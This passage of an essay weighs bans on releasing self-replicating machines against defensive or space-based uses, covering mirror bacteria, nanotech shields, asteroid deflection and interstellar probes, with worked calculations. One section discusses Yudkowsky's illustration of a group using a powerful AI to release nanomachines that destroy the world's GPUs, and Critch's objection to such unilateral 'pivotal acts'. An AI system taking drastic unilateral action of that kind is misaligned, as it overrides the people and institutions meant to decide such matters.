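These are good arguments against giving up the research, but most of them have little force against a ban on release alone. Such a ban is fairly easy to define, since European law has had a workable definition of release for organisms since 2001. It would create little bureaucracy, because hardly anyone would need to apply. Scientists could still study replicators in sealed laboratories, and factories could still use them.

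Reynolds's argument that an imperfect ban makes matters worse changes most when the ban covers release rather than research. If a few rogue states break a ban on research, they gain knowledge that nobody else has. Under a ban on release, everyone else still has the knowledge, the factories and whatever defences they have developed in closed facilities. An imperfect ban on release therefore doesn't disarm those who obey it, and Reynolds's conclusion no longer follows.

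An imperfect ban may still fail to prevent the disaster. Suppose that 10,000 groups are able to release a dangerous replicator, and that each has a 99.99 per cent chance of obeying the ban. The chance that at least one group disobeys is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. With only 100 such groups, it would be about 1 per cent. A ban on release therefore works much better when few people are able to break it. This may be why the Foresight drafters did not stop at release, and also wanted to keep the means of development, where possible, in the hands of people who had agreed to the guidelines.

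A secret laboratory can also hide a replicator until the day of its release, and by then punishing the culprit may do nothing to stop the spread. New Zealand's rabbit farmers and the author of Welchia had both carried out their releases before anyone could stop them. A ban on construction would let the authorities step in earlier, if they could find the laboratory.

A ban on building self-replicating machines would harm defenders more than a ban on releasing them. Hughes points out that a complete ban on work with smallpox, anthrax and Ebola would make it harder to develop vaccines against them. Similarly, engineers might need a captive replicator to find out what destroys it. A ban on release would let them keep one, and would rule out only a defence that has to be released before an attack. Joy called such a defence too "outlandishly dangerous" to deploy.

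Joy's best-known critics accept something close to a ban. Reynolds took part in the Monterey workshop and calls the guidelines a promising approach, partly because they rely more on professional norms than on law. He also accepts that a moratorium on particular aspects of nanotechnology might one day be appropriate. Freitas wants domestic and international legal sanctions against building any artificial replicator that is not "inherently safe", meaning that it cannot survive mutation or evolve and does not compete with living things for resources. He compares this to the law on explosives, under which anyone may buy a highway flare but only a few states may have nuclear weapons.

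Freitas's test would in principle allow the release of a replicator that met both conditions. But it is hard to see how a machine could copy itself from natural materials without competing with some living thing. A machine on bare desert rock might come close to avoiding that competition. People would still have to trust the designer's claim that the machine cannot evolve, which is very hard to test for a trillion copies.

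### Starting strict and relaxing later

Freitas and Merkle report that Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious". He didn't see this as a serious fault, because people could relax them as they gained experience, as they had done with the rules on recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms).

Dyson's remark contains a good argument for banning releases first. People can lift a ban that proves too strict, having lost only the benefits of the years in between, but they may be unable to recall machines they should not have released. The lost benefits may include lives, though, as the debate over malaria mosquitoes shows, so a ban that does little harm while nobody can build the machines may do much more once somebody can.

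The comparison with recombinant DNA is also imperfect. Biologists could learn a great deal about engineered bacteria in sealed laboratories, and the NIH could relax its rules as the results came in. Engineers can learn much less in a laboratory about how a replicator behaves in the open, and even small field trials misled the scientists who tested myxoma virus in Australia. A ban on releasing any replicator would therefore prevent engineers from gathering some of the evidence that would justify relaxing it. They could gather part of that evidence without breaking the ban by releasing machines that cannot copy themselves and tracking where they go and how long they last.

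American restrictions on engineered microbes provide some evidence about the drawbacks of a ban. According to a popular account quoted by Freitas, an oil-eating bacterium was patented in 1981, and worries about "mutant bacteria" soon led Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency to forbid the use of engineered microbes outside sealed laboratories. This delayed the biological clean-up of oil by a few years, until scientists had developed better oil-eating bacteria without genetic engineering. After large field tests in 1988, the agency reported that these bacteria removed oil at about a fifth of the cost of earlier methods. The ban did less harm than its opponents might have feared because there was a substitute. But the substitute was also a replicator, so we can learn little from this case about going without replicators altogether.

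In 2003 the United States came close to studying the question officially. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute and the inventor Ray Kurzweil testified to the House Science Committee that April, and the Foresight guidelines influenced the wording of an amendment to a bill on nanotechnology research. The version the House passed on 7 May called for a study, within six years, of whether safe nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies. The subjects to be studied included self-replicating machines and "the release of such machines or devices in natural environments".

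The final law dropped this and asked only for a one-time study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible for making materials and devices. Freitas and Merkle called the change unfortunate. They also quote Reynolds, who feared that if officials read the new wording narrowly, it might be an early sign that they were not serious about molecular manufacturing.

One defense of Congress is that the machines did not exist. Lewis made a similar argument in 2009, estimating that self-replicating molecular systems were still decades away and that no work planned for the next decade or so was waiting for rules about escape. Phoenix, too, worried more about large numbers of powerful weapons that don't replicate than about replicators. These are reasons to spend most effort on other dangers, but a single study would have taken little of it. An early rule also has the advantage that nobody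 yet has a factory, a career or an army that depends on the machines.

### The call not to make mirror bacteria

Biologists are now debating a similar rule for *mirror bacteria*, living replicators that nobody has made. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

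In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in the journal *Science*. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence shows they are safe, and that funders should not fund work aimed at creating them. Some of the group had hoped to build mirror cells.

The scientists worry mainly that other living things would have trouble fighting mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise and break down microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, and many of these defences might fail against reversed molecules. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and microscopic predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble eating much of the food around them, but some nutrients are the same in both forms, and the scientists thought these might be enough for the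 bacteria to spread through soil, water, plants, animals and people.

They did not think built-in safeguards would solve the problem. An engineer could make the first mirror bacterium depend on a synthetic nutrient, but somebody else could then use the same methods to make one without that dependence. They therefore opposed making the bacteria at all, even in a sealed laboratory. The same reasoning supports Freitas's moratorium on experiments. Mirror bacteria are biological, however, so his moratorium would not cover them, and his distinction between machines and organisms no longer looks like a good guide to danger.

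The call also relies on the necessity test. Mirror molecules may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. Adamala and her colleagues therefore did not ask for work on the molecules to stop.

Critics doubt that research on mirror molecules can be kept separate from work towards mirror cells. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that fears about an organism that is still a long way off should not stop research on mirror molecules. A mirror version of the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, is a hard case because it would be very useful for producing drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. This is the problem of definition that Reynolds raised. It is less severe here because the goal is specific and relatively few laboratories have the skills, whereas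 Joy wanted to restrict whole fields.

The danger is also uncertain because it is inferred from ordinary biology, and the scientists who called for restraint thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. As of late 2026, there is no sign that anyone has made one. The restraint seems to depend mainly on scientists and funders, who give up little by it at present. A permanent ban on mirror bacteria is easier to defend than a flat ban on releasing self-replicating machines, because people have described catastrophes that only such machines could avert, and nobody has described one that only mirror bacteria could.

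## Could defence against hostile replicators justify releasing others?

Somebody who wanted a ban on release to make an exception for defensive replicators could argue in four steps:

1. Somebody may build and release a hostile replicator despite a ban.
2. Its population would grow exponentially, so a response that began late might never catch up.
3. Defences must therefore be in place before the attack.
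4. To keep up with the attackers, the defenders may have to multiply as fast as they do.

If this argument is right, refusing to release defensive replicators is a grave risk, because it leaves everyone exposed to the first person who breaks the ban and releases hostile ones.

Somebody might break a ban on releasing replicators. Freitas and Merkle quote the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which thought that replicators able to eat living matter would have almost no military or commercial value, but that blackmailers might use them and irresponsible hobbyists might release them. Computer viruses show how this could happen. In 2004 the journalist Clive Thompson visited an Austrian programmer named Mario, who had put a program online that generated malicious software for anyone who answered a few questions. Mario warned his users that spreading the results was illegal. Thompson found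 that the best virus writers often publish their code without spreading it, and that people who barely understand the code then spread it. A physical replicator would be far harder to build, but once somebody had published a working design, later builders would need less skill.

### What people have proposed to release

Only one of the main proposals for a defence clearly involves machines that copy themselves in the open.

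Drexler, in *Engines of Creation*, called an automated defence against dangerous replicators an *active shield*, to distinguish it from a fixed wall. He imagined tiny machines that would work like white blood cells but could fight replicators of every kind. The comparison leaves open whether factories would make the machines or the machines would copy themselves, since bone marrow makes most white blood cells but some also divide when they meet an infection. Drexler expected dangerous replicators to be much easier to design than a system that could stop them, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. He therefore wanted engineers to develop both attacks and defences in the laboratory before anyone relied on a shield.

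In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if an attack is easier to develop than a defence, there will probably be a period in which somebody could release a destructive replicator and nobody could stop it. He wanted defences to be ready before many independent powers had the means to attack. His argument is about the order in which people develop attacks and defences, so it applies equally to defences that copy themselves and those that don't.

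Freitas wanted defensive agencies to make "overwhelming quantities" of defenders in advance and position them where they could respond at once. Ideally, he wrote, the defenders would not self-replicate, so that using them would add very little risk to the environment. "Ideally" allows exceptions, but the clean-up method he worked out in most detail, which sweeps the air with fine nets, uses only machines that cannot copy themselves.

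Jacobstein's 2006 proposal for an "immune system" is the one that does involve replicators. The system would monitor the environment and respond rapidly to attacks. He wanted its replicators to be non-autonomous, able to copy themselves in the open only while their operators supplied something such as a broadcast signal or a vitamin.

Also in 2006, Michael Vassar and Freitas drafted the NanoShield proposal for the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival. The foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) mentions two possible components, orbiting laser platforms and huge curtains of "utility fog", a material made of tiny robots that link together. Neither has to copy itself in the open, since factories could make both. The foundation said it would not fund either in the near future.

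A new fund was meant to pay for a study that might show that hostile replicators are less of a threat than people fear. In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*, Freitas asked for $30,000 to study whether machines can build diamond parts atom by atom at room temperature. His earlier calculations suggested that the process is extremely reliable at about 80 kelvin (−193°C), but that unwanted reactions might occur at room temperature, and one misplaced atom could ruin a copy. A desktop factory could refrigerate the delicate steps, but a microscopic replicator would have no room for spare production lines or for checking every step.

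If Freitas's suspicion is correct, neither hostile nor defensive replicators could build diamond copies of themselves in the open, but refrigerated factories could still make defenders. This limit would not protect anyone from replicators made of other materials. Bacteria, for example, copy themselves at room temperature without diamond.

### A race between two replicators

The easiest way to check the claim that defenders must multiply as fast as attackers is with numbers. Suppose somebody releases one hostile machine and its population doubles at a steady rate. Ten doublings later, when there are 1,024 attackers, somebody else releases one defender that copies itself at the same rate. If the two populations don't interact, there will always be 1,024 attackers for every defender. After another 30 doublings, there will be about 1.1 trillion attackers and 1.1 billion defenders.

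Copying at the same speed only stops the odds from getting worse. To improve them, the defenders have to destroy attackers. Let m be the number of attackers that each defender destroys in one doubling time. After n doublings, the number of attackers per defender is

1,024 − m × n

If m is 1, the defenders need 1,024 doublings to win, and the attackers would use up the planet long before that. If m is 100, the defenders win after just over ten doublings, but the attacking population first grows to about 64,000, or 63 times its size when the defence began. The outcome therefore depends much more on how quickly each defender can destroy attackers than on whether it copies itself.

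The calculation also overstates the defenders' strength, because it lets them fight and copy themselves at full speed at the same time. Freitas argues that attackers are at a disadvantage because they must replicate while hiding or defending themselves, whereas defenders that don't replicate can put all their effort into attacking. He adds that a complex machine usually takes more material, energy and time to build than to disable. Defenders that replicate still benefit from that difference, but they can no longer put all their effort into attacking.

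Defenders that copy themselves need raw material. If they take it from living matter, as the attackers do, they add to the destruction and give off a similar amount of heat for each kilogram they build. Heat is the main limit on how fast replicators can consume the living world, so a defence that grew as large as the attack could add greatly to the damage even if it won. Freitas points out that disabling a replicator should take much less energy than the replicator uses to copy itself once, so a stock of defenders built in advance should produce little heat by comparison.

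Defenders might instead build their copies only from captured attackers. This kind of vitamin architecture has a safety advantage, because the defenders would run out of parts when the attackers were gone. But they might run out too early. Once attackers became rare, most defenders would find nothing to build with, and after these defenders wore out, the surviving attackers could multiply again. *Virus wars*, a paper on using one virus to block the spread of another, warns that an agent's ability to kill or interfere with its target is not enough if the population dynamics are wrong. On Marion Island, the cat virus left about 600 cats for people to trap and hunt. A replicating defence may need a similar team to remove the last attackers, and if the team can do that everywhere on Earth, it is less clear that the replicators were needed.

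### A stock prepared in advance

Now suppose that people have prepared defenders that cannot copy themselves. A stock of S defenders can hold A attackers steady if

S ≥ 0.69 × A / m

where 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) converts doublings into a rate of growth. With 1,024 attackers, and each defender destroying 100 per doubling time, eight defenders are enough to stop the population from growing. A hundred defenders would eliminate it in about a tenth of a doubling time, while the single replicating defender in the earlier example needed more than ten doublings.

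Preparation therefore matters far more than replication in this example. The argument for a defensive release is right that defences should be ready before an attack, but its claim that they must multiply as fast as the attacker is wrong in most cases. The release fails the necessity test if people could have made a large enough stock of defences themselves.

The weakness of a stock of non-replicating defenders is its fixed size. Each time the attackers double before the response begins, the number of defenders needed doubles too, so if eight would have been enough at first, about 7,300 are needed after ten more doublings. If the attack is a thousand times larger than planned for, the stock will lose, while replicating defenders might still win eventually if they found enough material. Factories could produce reinforcements, but a factory that takes a week to double its capacity can't keep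 up with a machine that copies itself every few minutes. An enemy might also destroy the stock and the factories first. In these cases, releasing replicating defenders could pass the necessity test.

Even then, people could keep the defensive replicators in sealed stores around the world until an attack came, and open them only if the ordinary stock was failing. The delay would let the attackers double a few more times, the stores could leak, and somebody would have to decide within hours whether to open them. But most years would presumably pass without an attack, and in those years the defenders would do no harm. Permanent release is therefore hard to justify unless even a brief delay would be fatal.

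The size of the stock of defenders depends heavily on how long it takes to find attackers. According to Freitas, the ratio of the defenders' mass to the attackers' mass must be at least the time needed to find and destroy one attacker divided by the time an attacker takes to copy itself. He estimates that replicators on the sea floor that copy themselves every 1,000 seconds would become detectable from their warmth once they totalled about 20,000 tonnes. 200 tonnes of defenders could contain them if a defender needed ten seconds to find and destroy each one, but the defence would require about 1.7 million tonnes if it needed a day.

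Freitas expects finding and destroying an attacker to take much less time than copying. That is reasonable for his sea-floor case, where there would be about 20 million attackers per square metre, but less so at the beginning of an attack or the end of a clean-up, when a defender might search for months without finding one. This shortage of targets would affect replicating defenders just as badly.

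A late response may also have a better chance than the argument suggests. In Freitas's scenario of airborne replicators that run on sunlight, the machines begin to shade each other once they have darkened the sky. Their total mass then grows at a constant rate instead of doubling, and he thinks defenders could quickly catch up. However, the margin may be small. On his figures, a set of nets needs a day to sweep the atmosphere, and in that time the replicators could make about 31 times the mass needed to block the sun, while the nets could hold only about 28 times that mass. A second set of nets would provide enough room if people had already made one.

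### Watching for an attack

Freitas thought a malicious attacker's best strategy would have two phases. The machines would first multiply as stealthily as possible, then stop copying themselves and destroy things. Of the defenders' advantages, only superior preparation remains fully effective in the second phase, so he wanted people to find the machines during the first phase.

His example of an attack on one person shows why. He calculates that five trillion machines, each two microns across, could kill somebody in a second by drilling through tissue. A hundred million of them, weighing about a milligram, would take around 60 years. A person whose defences could reliably detect a milligram of machines would have plenty of time to deal with the attack.

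To detect that little, he imagines 100 billion monitoring machines circulating in the body. Each would spend 100 seconds searching a cell for intruders, and together they would check every cell once a day. If a milligram of intruders were spread evenly through the body, a monitor would find the first one in about a millisecond. Finding them all would be much harder, because the monitors would check only one cell in a thousand in the 100 seconds that a fast replicator needs to copy itself. They could raise the alarm, but they could not contain intruders that were still copying at that speed unless many more defenders arrived or the intruders were close together.

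Freitas also considers monitoring every plant, animal and fungus on Earth. He estimates that this would take about 10^21 machines with a combined volume of 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts, roughly 0.1 per cent of the power humanity generated at the time. The machines would visit each cell about once a year. None of them would have to replicate, so the plan avoids the main danger discussed here. But it would put machines inside every person, including people who had refused them, and that needs its own justification.

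### The dangers of the shield itself

Bill Joy thought a shield like Drexler's was too dangerous to deploy because nothing could prevent it from developing an autoimmune problem and attacking the living world. In Nanotechnology Now's *The Superswarm Option* (2004), the novelist John Robert Marlow also calls Drexler's concept "seemingly suicidal", but admits that having no alternative troubled him. He then worked out his own and offered it for discussion, without proposing that anyone carry it out.

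Freitas and Merkle reply that a ban would hold back the defenders. That is a good reason to develop defences, but Joy is objecting here to deploying them. Freitas and Merkle's comparison with firefighting partly supports him, because extinguishers, sprinklers, fire engines and the fleets of aircraft used on the largest forest fires don't spread by themselves. Firefighters do sometimes burn a strip of forest to stop a larger fire, but they try to light it where they can contain it.

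Attacks on the wrong targets would be a problem for any shield. In Freitas's sea-floor scenario, the lowest millimetre of water would contain roughly equal numbers of hostile machines and living cells of similar size. Checking the whole living world once a year would mean examining 3 × 10^26 cells. If the shield wrongly destroyed one healthy cell in a billion, the loss would be 3 × 10^17 cells a year, or only about 2,400 tonnes across the entire Earth. Random errors at this rate would be tolerable. The serious danger is a systematic error, such as a shield that misidentifies one species of plankton as hostile every time.

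Replication makes a systematic targeting error much worse. If defenders that cannot replicate attack the wrong species, their numbers limit the damage, and people can stop adding more. Defenders that copy themselves whenever they find a target will multiply as they attack that species, and may continue until it is gone. Testing would catch some of these errors, but nobody could test the defenders against every species, including the many that biologists have never described.

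Jacobstein used the comparison with autoimmune disease to discuss a different danger, deliberate capture. He accepted that skilled people might reprogram a shield to attack itself. He replied that real immune systems are very successful despite being imperfect, and that engineers should build redundant layers of security and keep improving them quickly. That answer is fair if capture would at worst stop the shield from working, but it is much less reassuring if an enemy could use the captured machines as weapons. Distance would normally slow an attack from a single site, but an enemy who captured a worldwide shield would have machines everywhere from the start. If those machines could also copy themselves, the enemy would not need to build any.

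The comparison with the immune system is too generous in another way. Jacobstein notes that natural defences have evolved over millions of years, but during that time disease killed enormous numbers of animals with inadequate defences. Engineers could not learn from a planetary shield's failures in the same way, because there is only one living world in which to test it.

Improving a shield may also start an arms race. Jacobstein expected a "predator-prey" cycle, in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other's designs. Bostrom warned that states with nanotechnology could end up in an arms race even if people developed good defences against a limited attack. Any neighbour whose factories or hospitals rely on tiny machines has good reason to regard a machine that finds and destroys other machines as a weapon, even if its owner considers it a shield. Examining the hardware wouldn't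 resolve the neighbour's doubts, since the owner could later change the list of targets.

It would help if countries shared designs, let inspectors examine the target lists and agreed on the size of each stock. Such an agreement is much easier to check when the machines cannot replicate. An inspector who counted a billion non-replicating defenders would know roughly what they could do, but one who counted a thousand replicators would have little idea how many there would be a month later.

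### Who would run it

A worldwide shield would also give its operator great power, because someone would have to decide which replicators counted as dangerous, and a government could include its opponents' equipment. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* takes this danger as seriously as the attack itself, arguing that a central authority strong enough to stop every rogue individual would attract people who want power, and would be a target for blackmail and takeover even if good people ran it. Countries that feared such an authority might attack before it was ready. Automation also makes abuse easier, since a soldier may refuse an illegitimate order, but a machine will obey unless its designers built in a way to refuse.

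The chapter's solution is a "multipolar" shield, with many separate parts that watch for attacks and watch each other. If one part goes rogue, the others must be able to gather enough force to stop it. Widely spread sensors would collect their data in encrypted form to limit spying. The chapter still calls this amount of surveillance appalling, and accepts it only on the assumption that people cannot prevent such surveillance and can at best choose who controls it.

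Mutual suspicion is a sensible principle, and for machines that don't replicate it could work like a balance of power. If ten operators have equal stocks and one goes rogue, it faces nine times its own strength. If the machines do replicate, the rogue operator can let its stock multiply in secret. After ten doublings it will have about 1,000 times as many machines as it started with, more than 100 times as many as the other nine operators combined. The others could let their machines replicate too, but they would start late, and stopping one rogue operator would then require ten populations of replicators to grow at once.

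The operators could try to prevent this by holding the vitamin or the broadcast keys jointly, so that no machine could copy itself unless most operators agreed. That would protect against one rogue operator but slow the response to a real attack. The more people who can block copying, the smaller the defence's advantage over a stock of machines that never copy themselves.

### Destroying computer chips

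A well-known example in writing about AI would use released replicators to destroy computer chips rather than hostile replicators. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks somebody will probably build an AI that kills everyone, and he argues that the first group with a sufficiently powerful and controllable AI would have to use it to stop others from building a dangerous one. His illustration in *AGI Ruin* (2022) is to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips on which companies train large AI models, using nanomachines that would hunt them down in the open. He had specified in a discussion published in 2021 that the machines would be self-replicating.

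Yudkowsky offered this example as a rough guide to how drastic an effective act would have to be, not as a plan. He wrote that he would not want to do it, because machines that had to operate in such a complicated environment would be needlessly difficult to make safe. As a real proposal, it would also have trouble meeting the necessity test, since only a few factories make the most advanced chips and governments can find them without nanomachines.

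Earlier the same year, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch had objected to planning unilateral acts of this kind at all. If a company intends to shut down every rival project by force, its rivals have reason to distrust it and race against it, and its own staff must work for an organisation that expects to impose its will on the world. Critch thought that if the world needed to restrict dangerous hardware, it would be better to persuade other people and institutions to take part. His objection applies equally to a group that secretly prepares a replicating shield, because the plan could provoke rivals long before the group had anything to release. It applies much less to a stock of non-replicating defenders that many countries build together and let each other inspect.

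## Is a release in space easier to justify?

Space looks like the safest place for a deliberate release. An asteroid has no people or ecosystem to harm, and a machine designed to work there, in a vacuum and almost without gravity, would probably not work on Earth. The most concrete proposal to use replicators against an existential risk is also set in space. *Robust Asteroid Impact Mitigation by Viral Infection-Induced Exocytosis* (Ellery, 2020) proposes landing a 10-tonne self-replicating payload on an asteroid that is going to hit Earth.

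### Taking an asteroid apart

The payload would be a small factory that digs up rock, melts it with focused sunlight and makes parts from it. With each copy of itself, the factory would also build a mass driver and the mirrors to power it. A mass driver is an electric gun in which coils along a barrel switch on in turn to pull a load forward. Ellery's version is 15 metres long and throws 20 kilograms of rock at 2.5 kilometres a second, 80 times a second. Each throw pushes the asteroid the other way, as exhaust pushes a rocket. Once there were enough machines, they would stop copying themselves and throw off the rest of the asteroid. Ellery compares this to exocytosis, in which a living cell expels material.

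Each new machine would consist of a 10-tonne factory, a 10-tonne mass driver and 100 tonnes of mirrors. Ellery assumes that a factory digs 200 kilograms of rock a second, as a mechanical digger does on Earth, and turns a thousandth of it into machinery. At that rate, each machine builds two more in 14 days, tripling the number of machines.

| | Bennu (0.5 km across) | A 10 km asteroid |
|---|---|---|
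| Mass | 7 × 10^10 kg | 10^15 kg |
| Generations of copying | 3 | 10 |
| Machines throwing rock | 15 | 59,049 |
| Time spent copying | 42 days | 140 days |
| Time spent throwing | 34 days | 118 days |
| Total | 76 days (2.5 months) | 258 days (8.5 months) |

The larger asteroid, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, takes 3.4 times as long as Bennu. The ratio is this high because Ellery's machines stop copying long before they use up the asteroid. The fifteen on Bennu weigh 1,800 tonnes, or less than 0.003 per cent of its mass. Bennu therefore needs only three generations, and the larger body's extra mass adds seven. If a 10-tonne seed had to turn the whole asteroid into copies of itself, it would need about 23 doublings for Bennu and 37 for the larger body, which is only 1.6 times as many.

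Ellery chose the number of machines that would make the copying time and the throwing time roughly equal, which isn't the fastest choice. Three full generations would produce 27 machines on Bennu, and they would finish in about 60 days. Twelve generations on the larger asteroid would finish in about 181 days.

These times start when the payload lands. Ellery estimates that a mission would take at least three years from the first plans to arrival at the asteroid. He assumes that the payload brings quartz crystals for the machines' sensors, because growing them takes 40 to 80 days. The crystals could serve as a vitamin, since machines that ran out of them could make no more copies. Ellery doesn't present them as a safeguard, and they would be a weak one if the machines could grow their own, because copying would then slow down but not stop.

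The mirrors are the most doubtful part of the design. Each mass driver needs 110 of them, each a kilometre across, so fifteen machines would have to arrange 1,650 mirrors around an asteroid half a kilometre wide. Ellery gives each mirror a mass of one tonne, but he also quotes 0.1 kilograms per square metre as typical for inflatable structures. On that basis, each mirror would weigh nearly 80 tonnes, and a generation would take almost three years instead of 14 days.

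### One mass driver may be enough

The plan does not seem to need replication at all. To make an asteroid miss Earth, people have to change its speed only slightly. By Ellery's rule, the change is 3.5 centimetres a second with a year's warning, and proportionally less with more time. He calculates that a single mass driver would change Bennu's speed by 5.7 × 10^-5 metres a second, so that it would need more than 560 years' warning. This is his reason for wanting hundreds of mass drivers, and so for wanting replication. But the push from one mass driver is

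(1,600 kg × 2,500 m/s) / (7 × 10^10 kg) ≈ 5.7 × 10^-5 m/s

for every second that it runs, because it throws 1,600 kilograms a second. Ellery appears to have taken the effect of one second for the total. If so, one mass driver could deflect Bennu in a little over ten minutes, after throwing off about 1,000 tonnes of rock. There would be no need to consume the other 99.998 per cent.

A real mass driver would produce much less thrust than planned. Bennu is a loose pile of rubble that might not withstand the recoil, and less power might be available. But even with 1 per cent of the planned thrust, the job would take about 17 hours.

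On the 10-kilometre asteroid, one mass driver at full thrust would need about 100 days to give the necessary push. The factory could shorten this by building more mass drivers. At Ellery's rate it would finish one, with its mirrors, every six or seven days, and together they would give the push within about 40 days of landing. The factory would not be a replicator, because it would not build another factory. On Ellery's own figures, then, the release fails the necessity test for both asteroids.

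Replication starts to help if the mass drivers are much weaker than planned. At 1 per cent of the planned thrust, a lone factory would take about a year to deflect the larger asteroid, while factories that copied themselves would take about three months. If the impact were a few years away, travelling to the asteroid would take up most of that time, so saving nine months could determine whether the plan worked.

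### Deflection without a factory

People have already moved an asteroid without building anything on it. On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft, which weighed about 580 kilograms, into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one. The impact changed Dimorphos's speed by about 2.7 millimetres a second and shortened its orbit by 33 minutes. NASA's minimum for success was 73 seconds. Debris flying off the surface made the push about 3.6 times as strong as it would have been from the spacecraft alone.

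Ellery wrote two years earlier that impacts like DART's would not work on rubble piles. Most researchers think Dimorphos is a rubble pile, so DART is good evidence against his claim, although other asteroids may throw off less debris. If Bennu reacted in the same way, a 10-tonne impactor at DART's speed, no heavier than Ellery's payload, would change its speed by about 3 millimetres a second. By Ellery's rule, that is enough with eleven years' warning. Bennu could not hit Earth until the late twenty-second century, so two spacecraft the size of DART would probably be enough to deflect it.

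With less warning, the main alternative is a nuclear explosion near the asteroid, which vaporises part of the surface and pushes the rest away. Ellery reports that this takes only a few months for objects between 50 and 500 metres across. For a 2-kilometre asteroid, he cites a proposal to send 10 to 15 one-megatonne bombs. Nobody has tested the method in space, and an explosion could break an asteroid into large pieces that stay on course. For a 10-kilometre asteroid at short notice, the bomb would need a yield of about a gigatonne, 40 times that of the largest American weapon ever built.

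Replicators would therefore improve our defences only if an asteroid many kilometres across were discovered a few years before impact and mass drivers turned out to be weak. Ellery estimates that a 10-kilometre body hits Earth once every 50 to 100 million years, which makes the chance one or two in a million per century. Astronomers know of three near-Earth asteroids of about that size, and none is a threat.

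Comets are harder to detect early. Ellery says those from the outermost solar system may give only six to nine months' warning, but this doesn't support his proposal, because his mission needs three years. A spacecraft that lands must also match the comet's speed, which may be over 50 kilometres a second, while an impactor or a bomb only has to intercept it.

Telescopes are a better use of the money. Ellery describes a proposed set of space telescopes that could give a year's warning of a 1-kilometre asteroid. He reports that surveys have already lowered the estimated risk of dying in an impact from about that of dying in a plane crash to about that of being killed by fireworks. They did this mostly by finding the large asteroids and showing that they would miss Earth.

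### Stopping the machines and steering the asteroid

Ellery's 2020 paper doesn't describe a way to stop the machines afterwards. They stop copying because their program switches them to throwing rock, and they stop throwing rock when there is none left. If people only deflected the asteroid, the machines would still have billions of tonnes of raw material. The replication cap that Ellery designed two years later would fit this plan well, since the machines need only three or ten generations.

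Even if the cap failed completely, the machines might do little harm. They would consume an asteroid that people were already prepared to lose, and would do serious damage only if they could reach another one. The plan doesn't require the copies to travel, so the blueprint could leave out engines and navigation, which would make empty space a barrier. On Earth, wind, water and trucks can carry machines that have no engines.

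Misuse worries me less in a machine that can only dig than in one that can move an asteroid.

Ellery objects to impactors and nuclear weapons partly because a rogue state or terrorists could turn them towards Earth. Yet he praises his own mass drivers because they could redirect an asteroid "at will". Anyone who captured them could therefore aim an asteroid at Earth. He also suggests steering small asteroids into Earth orbit to exploit them. The planners of NASA's cancelled Asteroid Redirect Mission thought it far too dangerous to bring a boulder even 3 metres across into high Earth orbit.

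Ellery thinks that once the technology exists, asteroid defence will need only "one or more privateers" seeking profit, and no concerted effort by governments. That would give private operators the power to move asteroids. With any method of deflection, even an honest operator could do harm by stopping too early, because too weak a push only moves the point of impact, perhaps from one country to another.

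### Sending replicators to the stars

In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler used self-replicating probes to argue that humans are alone in the galaxy. A probe would travel to another star, build copies of itself from local material, and send those on to other stars. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* quotes his estimate that such machines, with roughly human intelligence and the rockets of his day, could explore or colonise the galaxy in less than 300 million years. The galaxy is billions of years old, so if anyone had sent such probes long ago, they should be here by now. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* points out that one civilisation sending them would have been enough. Tipler still relied on the probes' absence in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007).

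Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that no prudent civilisation would build such probes. According to Centauri Dreams, they reasoned that the probes would be too much like viruses and would endanger both their makers and any species they met. Sagan and Newman also thought Tipler had assumed too slow a rate of copying. At a faster rate, the probes would already have begun to consume a huge share of the galaxy's raw materials.

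Sagan and Newman's explanation of why we see no probes is weak, because it requires every civilisation to be prudent, and every group within it that could build one. Ellery's *Self-replicating probes are imminent* dismisses it as one of several weak replies to Tipler. But their warning could be right even if their explanation is wrong, because releasing probes may be reckless whether or not somebody else has already done it.

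Tipler's conclusion that there is nobody else in the galaxy doesn't establish that a release would be harmless. His argument would at most rule out civilisations that send probes, and it doesn't cover microbes or animals. Freitas replied in 1983 that the evidence excludes only civilisations with greedy and highly visible technology, and that millions of others might exist unseen. Anyone who released probes because of Tipler's argument would be risking other beings' lives on a disputed inference from our not having seen anyone else.

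Another early objection was that radiation in space might alter the probes' programs and objectives. Science Frontiers describes letters to *Physics Today* that raised this concern in 1982. Ellery takes it seriously but thinks engineers can deal with it through error correction, a replication cap and a stored virus. He also holds that uncontrolled replication is not bad in itself, and that whether it is ethical depends on its purpose. This overlooks the possibility that an uncontrolled population might stop serving that purpose.

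Ellery suggests a cap of 24 generations for the galaxy. With two offspring per generation, his formula gives about 282 billion machines, though he states 424 billion. Even if the cap failed only once in a trillion copyings, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one failure, possibly in a machine tens of thousands of light years away. Ellery told Universe Today that replicators could spread "only so far as there are resources available". That is true, but it offers little reassurance because a whole galaxy's resources would be available to them.

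Radio signals travel faster than any probe, so recalling the probes would be physically possible. But suppose that probes copy themselves every 500 years and that something goes wrong 1,000 light years away. News of the fault takes 1,000 years to reach Earth, where someone must still be listening, and an order to stop takes another 1,000 years to get back. By then the faulty machines have had four more generations, enough to multiply 81-fold, and the fault may prevent them from responding.

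### Insurance against extinction

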